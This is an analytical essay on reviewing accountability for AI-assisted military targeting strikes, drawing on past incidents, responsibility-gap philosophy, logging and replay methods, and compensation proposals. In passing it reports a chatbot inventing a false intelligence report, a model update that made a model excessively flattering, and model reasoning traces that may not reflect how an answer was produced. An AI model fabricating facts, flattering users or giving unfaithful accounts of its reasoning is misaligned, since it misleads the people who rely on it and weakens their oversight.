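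Reviews have the most difficulty assigning fault for decisions made years earlier. None of the military reviews in the table publicly found fault with a named person or office for designing, testing or buying a system, or for maintaining a database. Hawley's study of the Patriot came close, but it was not an official inquiry into fault. The Canadian board's inquiry into Tarnak Farm shows that a review can have a wider scope. Its terms of reference included coordination between air and ground forces and any other relevant issue, but its published conclusion assigns fault only to the two pilots. The final report on Minab could be the first to go further, because its investigators have reportedly traced mistakes back several years.

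### Whether machines make the difference

All six problems occurred in cases with little automation, so AI did not create them. Sanctions did not vary consistently with the technology either. Automated air defence was involved in both the Vincennes case, where nobody lost a post, and the Flight 752 case, where the launcher's commander received a prison sentence. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pentagon releases video of deadly friendly-fire attack on British convoy* describes another attack in Iraq in 2003, in which American pilots mistook orange recognition panels for rocket launchers after a ground controller told them that no friendly forces were nearby. No machine was to blame for the error, and investigators found the pilots not at fault.

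Automation does seem to affect whether reviews assign fault. The Tornado shootdown and the Nasiriyah attack happened within a day of each other, and Central Command investigated both. In each case the people who fired had received a false identification and followed the procedures they had. At Nasiriyah the identification came from an air controller, and the board recommended disciplining him. For the Tornado it came from the Patriot's software, and Central Command publicly blamed none of the people who had set that software up. One pair of cases can't prove much, and the two errors differed in other ways. But when software replaces the person who identifies targets, investigators lose an obvious person to question, and they may not look for whoever set up the software.

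Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, says civilian casualties have often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He told Newsweek that using AI to copy existing military tasks can speed up this type of error, and that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

Generative AI can also invent the false fact. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) describes a recent episode in which a chatbot gave a special operations analyst a false report that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, and American forces almost boarded the ship. At Minab, by contrast, an investigator can at least look for the people who entered the false label or failed to correct it.

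### Responsibility gaps and many hands

Philosophers began arguing about machines and blame well before Maven. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, this principle divides responsibility clearly between user and maker. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. The operating instructions determine which of them is responsible, because they describe to the user what the device will do.

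Matthias argues that learning machines do not fit this arrangement. A lift might adjust itself to the traffic in an office building and one day leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor. The operator gave no wrong command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the behaviour because the lift had changed its own program after the sale. If the lift uses a neural network, nobody can directly read what it has learned, and if it learns by trial and error, mistakes are a necessary part of how it works. On this argument, nobody had enough control to be responsible. Society can either stop using such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept the gap in responsibility.

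Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war and reaches a stricter conclusion. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that, for reasons of its own, deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that blaming the designers would be unfair because they built the machine to make choices they could not predict. Blaming the officer who sent it would sometimes mean punishing someone for "actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). Punishing the machine would make no sense. But a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, partly out of respect for the dead and partly because their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

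These arguments do not fit the cases very well. The Patriot followed fixed rules that people had written. Maven's recommendations went to people for approval, and Sparrow concedes that human approval avoids the problem in the short to medium term, though he expects the pace of battle to eventually push people out of the decision. The Gaza accounts suggest that this can happen even while approval is still formally required, since an officer who spends 20 seconds on a target has very little control over the decision. Such an officer is a likely candidate for Elish's moral crumple zone.

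In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. He proposed judging each official by what that person contributed, knew and could have done, and he did not accept the involvement of others as an excuse in itself. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have had no way of knowing, and blaming the whole organisation, because that lets every individual in it escape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that technology worsens the problem because people and machines share tasks and affect each other, which makes it harder to reconstruct what happened.

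If Matthias and Sparrow are right, an inquiry with perfect records might still find nobody to blame. In Thompson's problem of many hands, the responsible people exist but are hard to find, so better records and a wider inquiry should help. Kunduz and the Black Hawk shootdown are clearly cases of Thompson's problem, and from what is known, so is Minab.

Several philosophers have replied to Sparrow. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to share responsibility for autonomous weapons. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that people in prestigious posts could agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. Families would then have someone to address, but that person might be a paid scapegoat with no more control than Sparrow's officer.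 *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that the underlying view is incoherent because it treats a machine as making genuine decisions but denies that it could be responsible for them.

### Answering for foreseeable failures

The most useful reply for a reviewer is that responsibility should not depend on control over a single output, because people who field a system, configure it, or hurry its users can often foresee the kind of failure that follows, even if they cannot predict a particular one. Matthias accepts something similar in a footnote, where he says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers. If Maven is right about 60 per cent of the time, as in the Pentagon's data, anyone who has read the figure should expect about 40 errors in the next 100 labels, even though nobody can say which ones will be wrong. An officer who orders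 strikes on all 100 without further checks has chosen to accept those errors.

The same reasoning applies to the Patriot's developers, who did not fully fix errors that tests had exposed, and to whoever left its worldwide classification criteria in place for Iraq. Responsibility for configuring Maven is less clear. Torpey reports that two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government remains primarily responsible for the quality of the input data. It is unclear, however, why some users believed Maven would catch outdated records. Buyers also choose what a system can do. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them.

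Foreseeability has limits as a test of fault. Every weapon fails sometimes, so a known error rate shows fault only if the risk was unreasonable, given the alternatives and the time available. Patriot crews had to stop ballistic missiles within seconds, which justified more automation than a planned attack on a fixed building would. If nobody had reason to expect that interference between radars would create the false missile track of April 2003, nobody was at fault for the track, but somebody was still responsible for an arrangement in which an order to get ready caused a launch. Sparrow accepts that war will include some accidents for which nobody can justly be held responsible, but he objects to weapons that make such cases typical.

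The people who decide how fast an operation moves may be the hardest to hold responsible. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review the intelligence behind a target. At Minab, the time pressure came from an order, given only days before the war, for a large assault. A general investigating the strike can ask which officers skipped a check, but is much less likely to ask whether the defence secretary or the president should have allowed time for it.

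## A review system for AI-assisted targeting

An inquiry can examine the people who set the pace of an operation only if its orders cover them and their decisions were recorded. American command investigations don't guarantee either condition. A legislature could ensure both before a war starts by fixing the scope of inquiries in law and requiring targeting software to keep certain records.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) names four requirements for holding anyone to account: identifiable people, a body that can question them, possible consequences, and records that let others trace what they did and why. Most of the cases so far lacked at least one of these. There is no usable record of whether software helped choose the target of the strike that killed al-Rawi. The Patriot's developers left many test reports, but no body with power over them asked whether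 they had failed in a duty.

### Triggers and deadlines

Reported deaths should not be the only trigger for a review. A wider set would include:

- a credible report that a strike harmed civilians or friendly troops
- a civilian death toll at least double the estimate
- a near miss, such as an attack that someone stopped because the target was a clinic
- a software failure that affected a target file, whether or not anyone fired
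- random selection from the strikes that seemed to go well

The Senate Armed Services Committee has approved text that would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Someone would still have to investigate the incidents recorded there. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a Senate bill that Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, defines a "covered incident" mainly as theft of a model, tampering with it, or dangerous behaviour by it. An attack on a school caused by an outdated database entry would not clearly count unless the defence secretary chose to include it.

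Random selection is probably the most useful trigger for a review, because it is the only one that can show how often the targeting process goes wrong. Reviewing one strike in a hundred would have meant about ten reviews for the first day of the war with Iran. Investigators could conduct the reviews weeks later, when staff are less busy, as long as the records survive.

Different parts of a review need different deadlines. Preserving evidence should start within the hour. If early facts point to a continuing danger, such as a batch of target files with old images, investigators should warn other units within a week. Civil aviation's Annex 13 calls for a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within 12 months, and those limits seem reasonable for reviews of strikes too. Hegseth's order allows command investigations 30 days in total. That is long enough to establish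 what a missile hit, but probably not to trace an error through years of database entries. Investigators who miss the final deadline should have to publish the reason.

### Who convenes the inquiry

The Pentagon's 2023 instruction bars people who took part in a strike from assessing its casualties. Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School*, by two researchers who have studied more than 200 military investigations, notes that the instruction has no such rule for full investigations. Appointing an outside investigator, as at Minab, is not enough if the report goes back to the command under review.

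A commander from another region could convene the inquiry instead. That would be quick, and the officer would already have access to the classified information, but commanders who may face a review later have some reason to be lenient. The defence secretary could convene it, as Perry and Austin did, but not credibly if the secretary ordered the campaign or cut the staff who might have caught the error. For serious cases, the best choice is a permanent office outside the military chain of command, similar to the National Transportation Safety Board. Its head would serve a fixed term and send each report to the secretary and Congress at the same time.

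Law alone would not protect such an office, since it did not protect Alvin Brown's seat on the transportation board or the jobs of most of the civilian protection centre's staff. Congress could fund the office outside the Pentagon's budget, which would make underfunding it harder but still possible.

The order that starts an inquiry also needs a standard scope. Just Security's article lists questions for the order to include, such as what the intended target was, what precautions the attackers took, whether they broke the law, and whether the military's intelligence system is good enough for operations in towns. None of them mentions software. After an AI-assisted strike, the order should also require investigators to establish which programs handled the target, who approved them for that use, and who decided how many targets the staff would process in the time available.

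The order should not presume the answer either. Lawfare quotes an unnamed official who said the Minab inquiry would determine "not if this happened, but how this mistake happened". It may well have been a mistake, but an inquiry also has to decide whether the mistake was reckless.

### Freezing the evidence

Nobody preserved the A-10s' tapes at Nasiriyah, and digital evidence can disappear faster than tape. AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, are especially difficult to investigate. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that the manipulated information that misleads an agent may exist too briefly to be found after the incident. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), agents' memory systems may not hold enough for an investigation. The targeting system therefore has to save evidence while people are using it.

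AI companies' ordinary retention periods are too short for such a review. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic stored users' inputs and its models' outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI offered some approved customers agreements to store nothing. These were commercial terms, and classified military systems may have different ones. But under a 30-day limit, the logs from the first day of the war with Iran would have been deleted before the investigating general submitted a report in April.

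Any of the triggers should start an automatic hold. The system would copy the strike record, the target database as it stood at the time, and the exact version of the software to a store that the command under review cannot edit.

Engineers can make tampering with a log detectable by adding to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, the codes after it no longer match. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) explains that a well-known method of this kind exposes changes to entries written before a break-in, but cannot stop an intruder from deleting those entries or adding false ones afterwards. A second copy of the log held by someone else is therefore at least as important as the codes.

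### The record each strike should leave

Gillibrand's bill would bar a senior official from approving AI to support lethal targeting until the system kept records good enough for an investigation. It does not specify what the records must contain. *Decision Trace Schema* surveyed more than 25 existing formats for logging automated decisions and found none that recorded all of a decision's context, logic, timing, human overrides and connections to other systems. The record of a strike should contain at least the following:

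| Item | What the system should save | What a reviewer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Each program and model, with its version, settings and standing instructions | Whether an update or a local setting changed the result |
| Source data | Each source, the date of the underlying image or report, and the date of the last check | Whether the file was out of date |
| Recommendation | The exact text, ranking or image on the user's screen | What the user had to go on |
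| Alerts | Each alert, who dismissed it, when and why | Whether anyone had a warning about this target |
| Time | How long each person had the file open, and how many files that person handled in the shift | Whether a real check was possible |
| Approvals | Each approver's name and role, the version of the file they saw, and any objections | Who decided, and whether the file changed afterwards |
| Pace | The order that set the number of targets, and the staffing estimate behind it | Who decided how much time reviewers would have |

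The record needs two dates for each source because the date of the last check alone would have made the Minab entry look current.

It should also identify every model involved. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven. According to the declaration, this work helped forces attack 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Anthropic's Claude has also been used in Maven, so a reviewer told only that "AI" contributed to a target would not know which company to ask.

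Review time is harder to record accurately. The same article finds that nearly all the military AI bills introduced in the Senate in May and June 2026 require some human control but do not specify how much time a reviewer needs for that control to be effective. Recording review times would at least let the military compare error rates for files reviewed for two minutes with those for files reviewed for 20. The measure is imperfect because an analyst can leave a file open during lunch or keep it open to look diligent.

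The software can save nearly all of this by itself, which addresses commanders' possible objection that nobody can fill in forms during a war. A person would have to type only when dismissing an alert or adding something learned outside the system. If 300 alerts needed a 15-second explanation each, every member of a ten-person team would spend seven and a half minutes on them. An air-defence crew with seconds to decide should type nothing, and investigators would rely on automatic recordings like those of the Vincennes.

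*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the developer of an AI agent responsible for building its log. The organisation that uses the agent configures and protects that log. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software keeps their logs consistent. The Pentagon would have to write a similar division of duties into its contracts, since Palantir, a model's developer and several military offices may each hold part of the record of one target. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) notes that car makers already have to keep end-to-end records for vehicle software. It says the first such rule to cover agents across several industries will probably come only after an accident.

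Good records do not amount to good oversight. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) makes this point about the European Union's AI Act, which treats logging and human oversight as separate duties. (The Act does not apply to military systems.)

### What replaying a case can prove

Once investigators have the record, they can run the case again. This is fairly simple for a program that recognises objects in images, since the same software should give the same image the same label, or very nearly. It is harder for a language model, which builds an answer piece by piece and usually chooses each piece partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. Engineers can reduce the variation by fixing the "temperature", which controls how random the choices are, and the "seed", the number from which the random choices start. Even then, small differences in how the hardware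 processes requests may change the result.

Therefore, only the saved output can establish what appeared on the analyst's screen on the night of the strike. A replay can show whether that output was typical and what influenced it.

Suppose a model recommended a building that turned out to be a school. Investigators restore the same version, settings and source documents and run the request 100 times. The model recommends the building in 92 of them, so the original recommendation was clearly not a fluke. They then replace the old description of the building with a current one, change nothing else, and run the request another 100 times. If the model recommends the building only six times, the old description was largely responsible for the recommendation. If the number stays near 92, newer data would not have helped, and the investigators should examine how the model used the data it had.

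This result still could not show whether the analyst would have rejected the building if the model had ranked it lower. It also could not show whether anyone was at fault, because that depends on what people knew and what their duties were. Replays are also poor at finding rare errors. If an error never appears in 100 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, or about 30 errors in 1,000 targets.

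Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. That text can help investigators, for example by revealing a false assumption, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always match the process that produced the answer. If investigators ask the model afterwards why it chose the building, its answer is even weaker evidence, because the model has to compose a new explanation.

Investigators should also run the target file through earlier versions of the software. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made one of its models excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together caused the problem. If the model's developer could not easily find the cause, a military investigator with only a summary of the changes would have little chance of finding it. Comparing the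 software's results before and after an update could at least show whether the update introduced the error.

Reviewers need access to software that companies regard as confidential. Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators of severe incidents could work at the developer's site, or through a special interface with technical support. Investigators could then publish their findings without releasing the model. The Pentagon should secure this access before it buys the software, because a company whose product may have contributed to a massacre has little reason to grant it later.

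### Separate tracks for learning and discipline

The Air Force's pair of crash boards is a good model for separating confidential safety interviews from discipline. After a strike, the safety and disciplinary teams would both receive the strike record and conduct separate interviews. But the disciplinary inquiry should open automatically, without a commander's order, if the facts suggest that someone broke a specific rule or that an official responsible for a safeguard failed to act on a warning. If the independent office finds that neither condition applies, it should have to publish its reasons.

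A serious objection to this arrangement is that it may make analysts defensive. If they know that the system logs every dismissed alert, they may look at alerts more carefully. But they may also reject sound targets to protect themselves, which could leave a missile launcher free to fire, or voice their disagreements only in unrecorded conversations. It is unclear from aviation's experience with confidential reporting which effect would be stronger.

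It might help if the rules barred commanders from punishing someone merely for dismissing an alert that turned out to be right, and required them to punish deliberate attempts to keep a discussion out of the record. The military could also test for the problem in exercises by giving two groups of analysts the same files and telling only one group that investigators would read the log.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026) argue for extending criminal liability instead. They want courts to treat decision-support systems such as Lavender and Gospel as "digital subordinates", so that the rules on command responsibility would cover what the systems do. They prefer this to strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. The idea has some appeal in cases where a commander keeps using a program after learning that it often marks civilians as fighters. But command responsibility normally depends on a crime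 by a subordinate, and a program has no intentions and cannot stand trial, so courts would have to decide what counts as a crime by software. It would be simpler to ask whether the commander knew about the errors and had a duty to act on them.

### Named owners for each safeguard

Before targeting software goes into use, the military should make one official responsible for each safeguard, because a recommendation addressed to a whole department is easy to ignore. One official would answer for keeping the database current, another for deciding when alerts appear, another for telling users what the software does not check, and another for providing enough reviewers. Investigators would then know which official should receive each finding.

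*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), which deals mainly with companies, similarly proposes that every AI agent have a human owner "bearing genuine accountability". Gillibrand's bill would require the Pentagon to name the accountable decision-makers and operators to Congress, normally 15 days before it first deploys a high-risk category of AI. Software that recommends targets for lethal operations would qualify. Both proposals assign people to a system as a whole. The resulting list might name the officers who use Maven but omit the manager of the database behind it, which would recreate Elish's moral crumple zone. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) assigns responsibility more broadly, since it holds that tracing a decision involves a system's designers and developers as well as its operators.

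Owners also need the power to act on problems. An official who is responsible for old database entries but can neither hire analysts nor suspend an entry is a scapegoat. Each owner should be able to switch off the function they are responsible for, or to send a superior a written objection that the superior has to answer. A superior who overrules the objection becomes responsible for the result.

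Lawsuits are unlikely to make the companies pay for defects. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) explains that the government indemnifies military contractors against product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences. The official who buys the software therefore has to use the contract to set deadlines for repairs, require access to logs, and make the company state what its product does not check.

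Buyers also need independent tests. According to Just Security's survey, a bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin would require proof that AI systems used in applying force make no more errors than trained people. If that rule covered decision-support systems, the early version of Maven would have failed, because it did worse than human analysts. The Senate committee's text would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check such systems in realistic conditions. However, the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

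### What to publish

Just Security's article on Minab argues that the Pentagon should release completed investigations in full, with only narrow redactions for privacy and security. Some details would help an enemy hide a launcher, such as which kinds of camouflage defeat an image-recognition program. Investigators could put these in a classified annex for Congress and release them once engineers have fixed the flaw. The age of an image, how many minutes a reviewer had and the job title of whoever dismissed an alert could be public.

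Publication should be automatic, perhaps 60 days after the investigators finish. An official outside the command under review could delay it for a year at a time, giving a public reason each time. The report could leave out the names of junior staff but should give the posts of senior officials and the type of sanction for each rank, which the Navy withheld after the Gettysburg shootdown.

The military should also publish yearly error rates from the randomly selected reviews. Federal law already requires a public annual report on the civilian protection centre. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) cost an estimated $2,450 to produce, so expense is a weak reason not to publish the error rates.

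### Compensation and war torts

Families should not have to wait for investigators to decide who was at fault. The duty of full reparation that Human Rights Watch (2026) cited after Minab covers only violations of the laws of war, so it does not apply when a strike kills civilians lawfully. American law allows voluntary ("ex gratia") payments, and the Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Reference Guide* traces this authority to annual defence acts.

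*War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) proposes that states should have to pay for the harm they cause civilians in armed conflict, whether or not the act was lawful. A tort is a civil wrong that obliges one party to pay another, as when a careless driver injures a pedestrian. Crootof first developed the idea for autonomous weapons and later extended it to all weapons. Under this proposal, a strike could be a war crime, a war tort, both or neither.

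In *The Case for War Torts* (2022), Crootof describes several possible institutions. A tribunal could hear claims against a state, a commission could pay them much as an insurer would, or claimants could choose between a quick payment and a lawsuit, as in the fund for victims of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Crootof avoids recommending one. The essay leaves open how much harm would qualify and what a claimant would have to prove, so nobody can yet estimate the cost.

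The proposal would fit well with a safety investigation. Payment would no longer depend on fault, so a family could still be paid if the investigation found an honest error. Survivors would also have somewhere to send names, photographs and testimony.

Crootof expects war torts to also encourage states to learn from their mistakes, by creating a central record of harm and making states pay for it. This is less certain, because payments from a national treasury might not affect the command that chose the target, and a government facing large bills might deny responsibility for more strikes. Charging the command's own budget would make it pay for its decisions, but would also give it a reason to dispute every claim.

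In *Frameworks for Accountability*, Abraham rejects two main parts of the proposal, arguing that only states should have a right to reparations, and only for breaches of the law of war. Abraham thinks Crootof blurs the difference between permissible harm and wrongdoing. The law does permit some attacks that kill civilians, and it would be odd to call a payment for one of them a remedy for a wrong. But a payment need not imply a wrong, since workers' compensation, one of Crootof's models, pays injured employees whether or not the employer was careless.

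Limiting reparations to states would be hard on the families in Minab. The United States would owe the money to Iran's government, and Crootof notes that governments have no obligation to pass such payments on to victims. Abraham has a stronger point about the purpose of a war. Under a rule that ignored that purpose, a country defending itself would owe money for its stray missiles on the same terms as the invader.

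Even without a treaty, a country's military could pay a family a standard sum once a casualty assessment concludes that a strike probably harmed civilians, without asking the family to give up any other claim. Just Security's article on Minab advises officials to consult survivors before paying and to keep payments private if publicity would endanger them. Paying families in Iran would require an exception to American sanctions.

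### Checking that the changes happen

The DoD Office of Inspector General could describe the cuts to the civilian harm programme but had no power to stop them. The Intercept (2026) reports that on the day the Inspector General's evaluation came out, the commander running the war with Iran said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The abandoned database could have helped to corroborate them.

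In *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, Margulies borrows tools from administrative law that could make such reversals harder. The military would first identify its own best past practice as a benchmark. Officials who wanted to change a policy would then publish a "civilian impact statement", invite comments from other agencies and outside groups, and explain their decision. Under such a rule, Hegseth would have had to publish his reasons for cutting the programme.

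Margulies argues that states' duty under the law of war to take "constant care" to spare civilians already requires some kind of systematic effort, but presents benchmarking only as a proposal. Benchmarking would not prevent a determined government from giving poor reasons, though a court or later inquiry could refer to those reasons.

The owner of each review recommendation could have 90 days to accept or reject it in public, as the US transportation secretary does. A year later, the inspector general would check the result by running a test rather than reading policy documents. If a command reported that its software now flags old images, for example, testers could put outdated files into an exercise and count how many the staff caught.

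### A worked example

An air force plans to strike 1,000 fixed targets in the first 24 hours of a war and has ten people to check the files. If all ten work the full 24 hours, they have a total of 14,400 minutes, or 14.4 minutes per target. If they each work a 12-hour shift, they have 7.2 minutes per target.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the entries, ten in all, are stale because the buildings have become homes, schools or clinics. If the reviewers catch 90 per cent of these, one wrong building stays on the list. If they catch half, five do. Each reviewer handles 100 files, of which on average only one is stale. Almost every file they check is therefore up to date, which encourages them to stop looking for errors.

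The software displays an alert on 300 files because their images are more than two years old. These files include eight of the ten stale entries. The operations chief, worried about the schedule, sends a written instruction to dismiss these alerts in batches. The reviewers still catch five stale entries by other means, but the air force attacks the remaining five buildings. One is a former barracks now used as a clinic, and 20 people die there.

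The strike record for the clinic contains a five-year-old image and an eight-month-old revalidation. A reviewer had the file open for four minutes and dismissed its alert along with 59 others. The record also contains a staff estimate that spending an hour on each target would require 42 reviewers, and an order signed by the commander that provided ten.

| Safeguard | Who answers for it | What the record shows | Likely finding |
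|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | The commander who ordered 1,000 strikes in a day | The commander saw the staffing estimate and went ahead | Fault, unless there was a strong reason to hit every target that day |
| Data | The head of the target database | The rules required a new image every two years; a superior had refused a request for more analysts | Fault by the superior, if the head reported that files were overdue |
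| Missed alert | The operations chief | A written instruction to dismiss alerts in batches | Fault |
| File check | The reviewer | Four minutes on the file; obeyed the instruction | No fault, since most trained reviewers would probably have done the same |
| Alert design | The official who set the two-year limit | Eight useful alerts out of 300 | A cause to fix, but probably no fault |

Aircraft and mobile launchers can move, so surprise is a good reason to strike them on the first day. The commander might argue that surprise required all 1,000 strikes that day, but that is a poor argument for attacking an old building whose file carries a warning. The commander could have limited the first day to the 700 targets without alerts. The reviewers would have had more than 20 minutes for each, and only two of the 700 entries were stale. If the reviewers had caught half of those, one wrong building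 would have remained instead of five. On the second day, they would have had 48 minutes for each of the other 300 files.

The air force could have found out in peacetime how many entries were stale, though the commander might also say that nobody knew. A random check of 100 of the 1,000 files would have had about a 65 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten stale entries, and a check of 300 about a 97 per cent chance. Testers could have measured the reviewers' catch rate by planting outdated files among the real ones. If staff had reported the stale-entry rate and the catch rate to the commander, he or she would have knowingly accepted about five attacks on the wrong buildings by ordering 1,000 strikes. If nobody measured these rates, investigators should ask who was responsible for doing so.

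The findings depend on the record. If the reviewer had dismissed the clinic's alert without being instructed to by a superior, the reviewer would be more at fault. If the clinic had been one of the two stale entries that carried no alert, the operations chief's instruction would still have been reckless, but it would not have caused those deaths. Investigators would instead ask whether the software's owner had told reviewers that the software checked the age of an image but not what the image showed.

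The order for 1,000 strikes in a day might have come from a defence minister or a president. The independent office could publish who gave the order, along with the staffing estimate, but disciplining that person would be up to the legislature and the voters.
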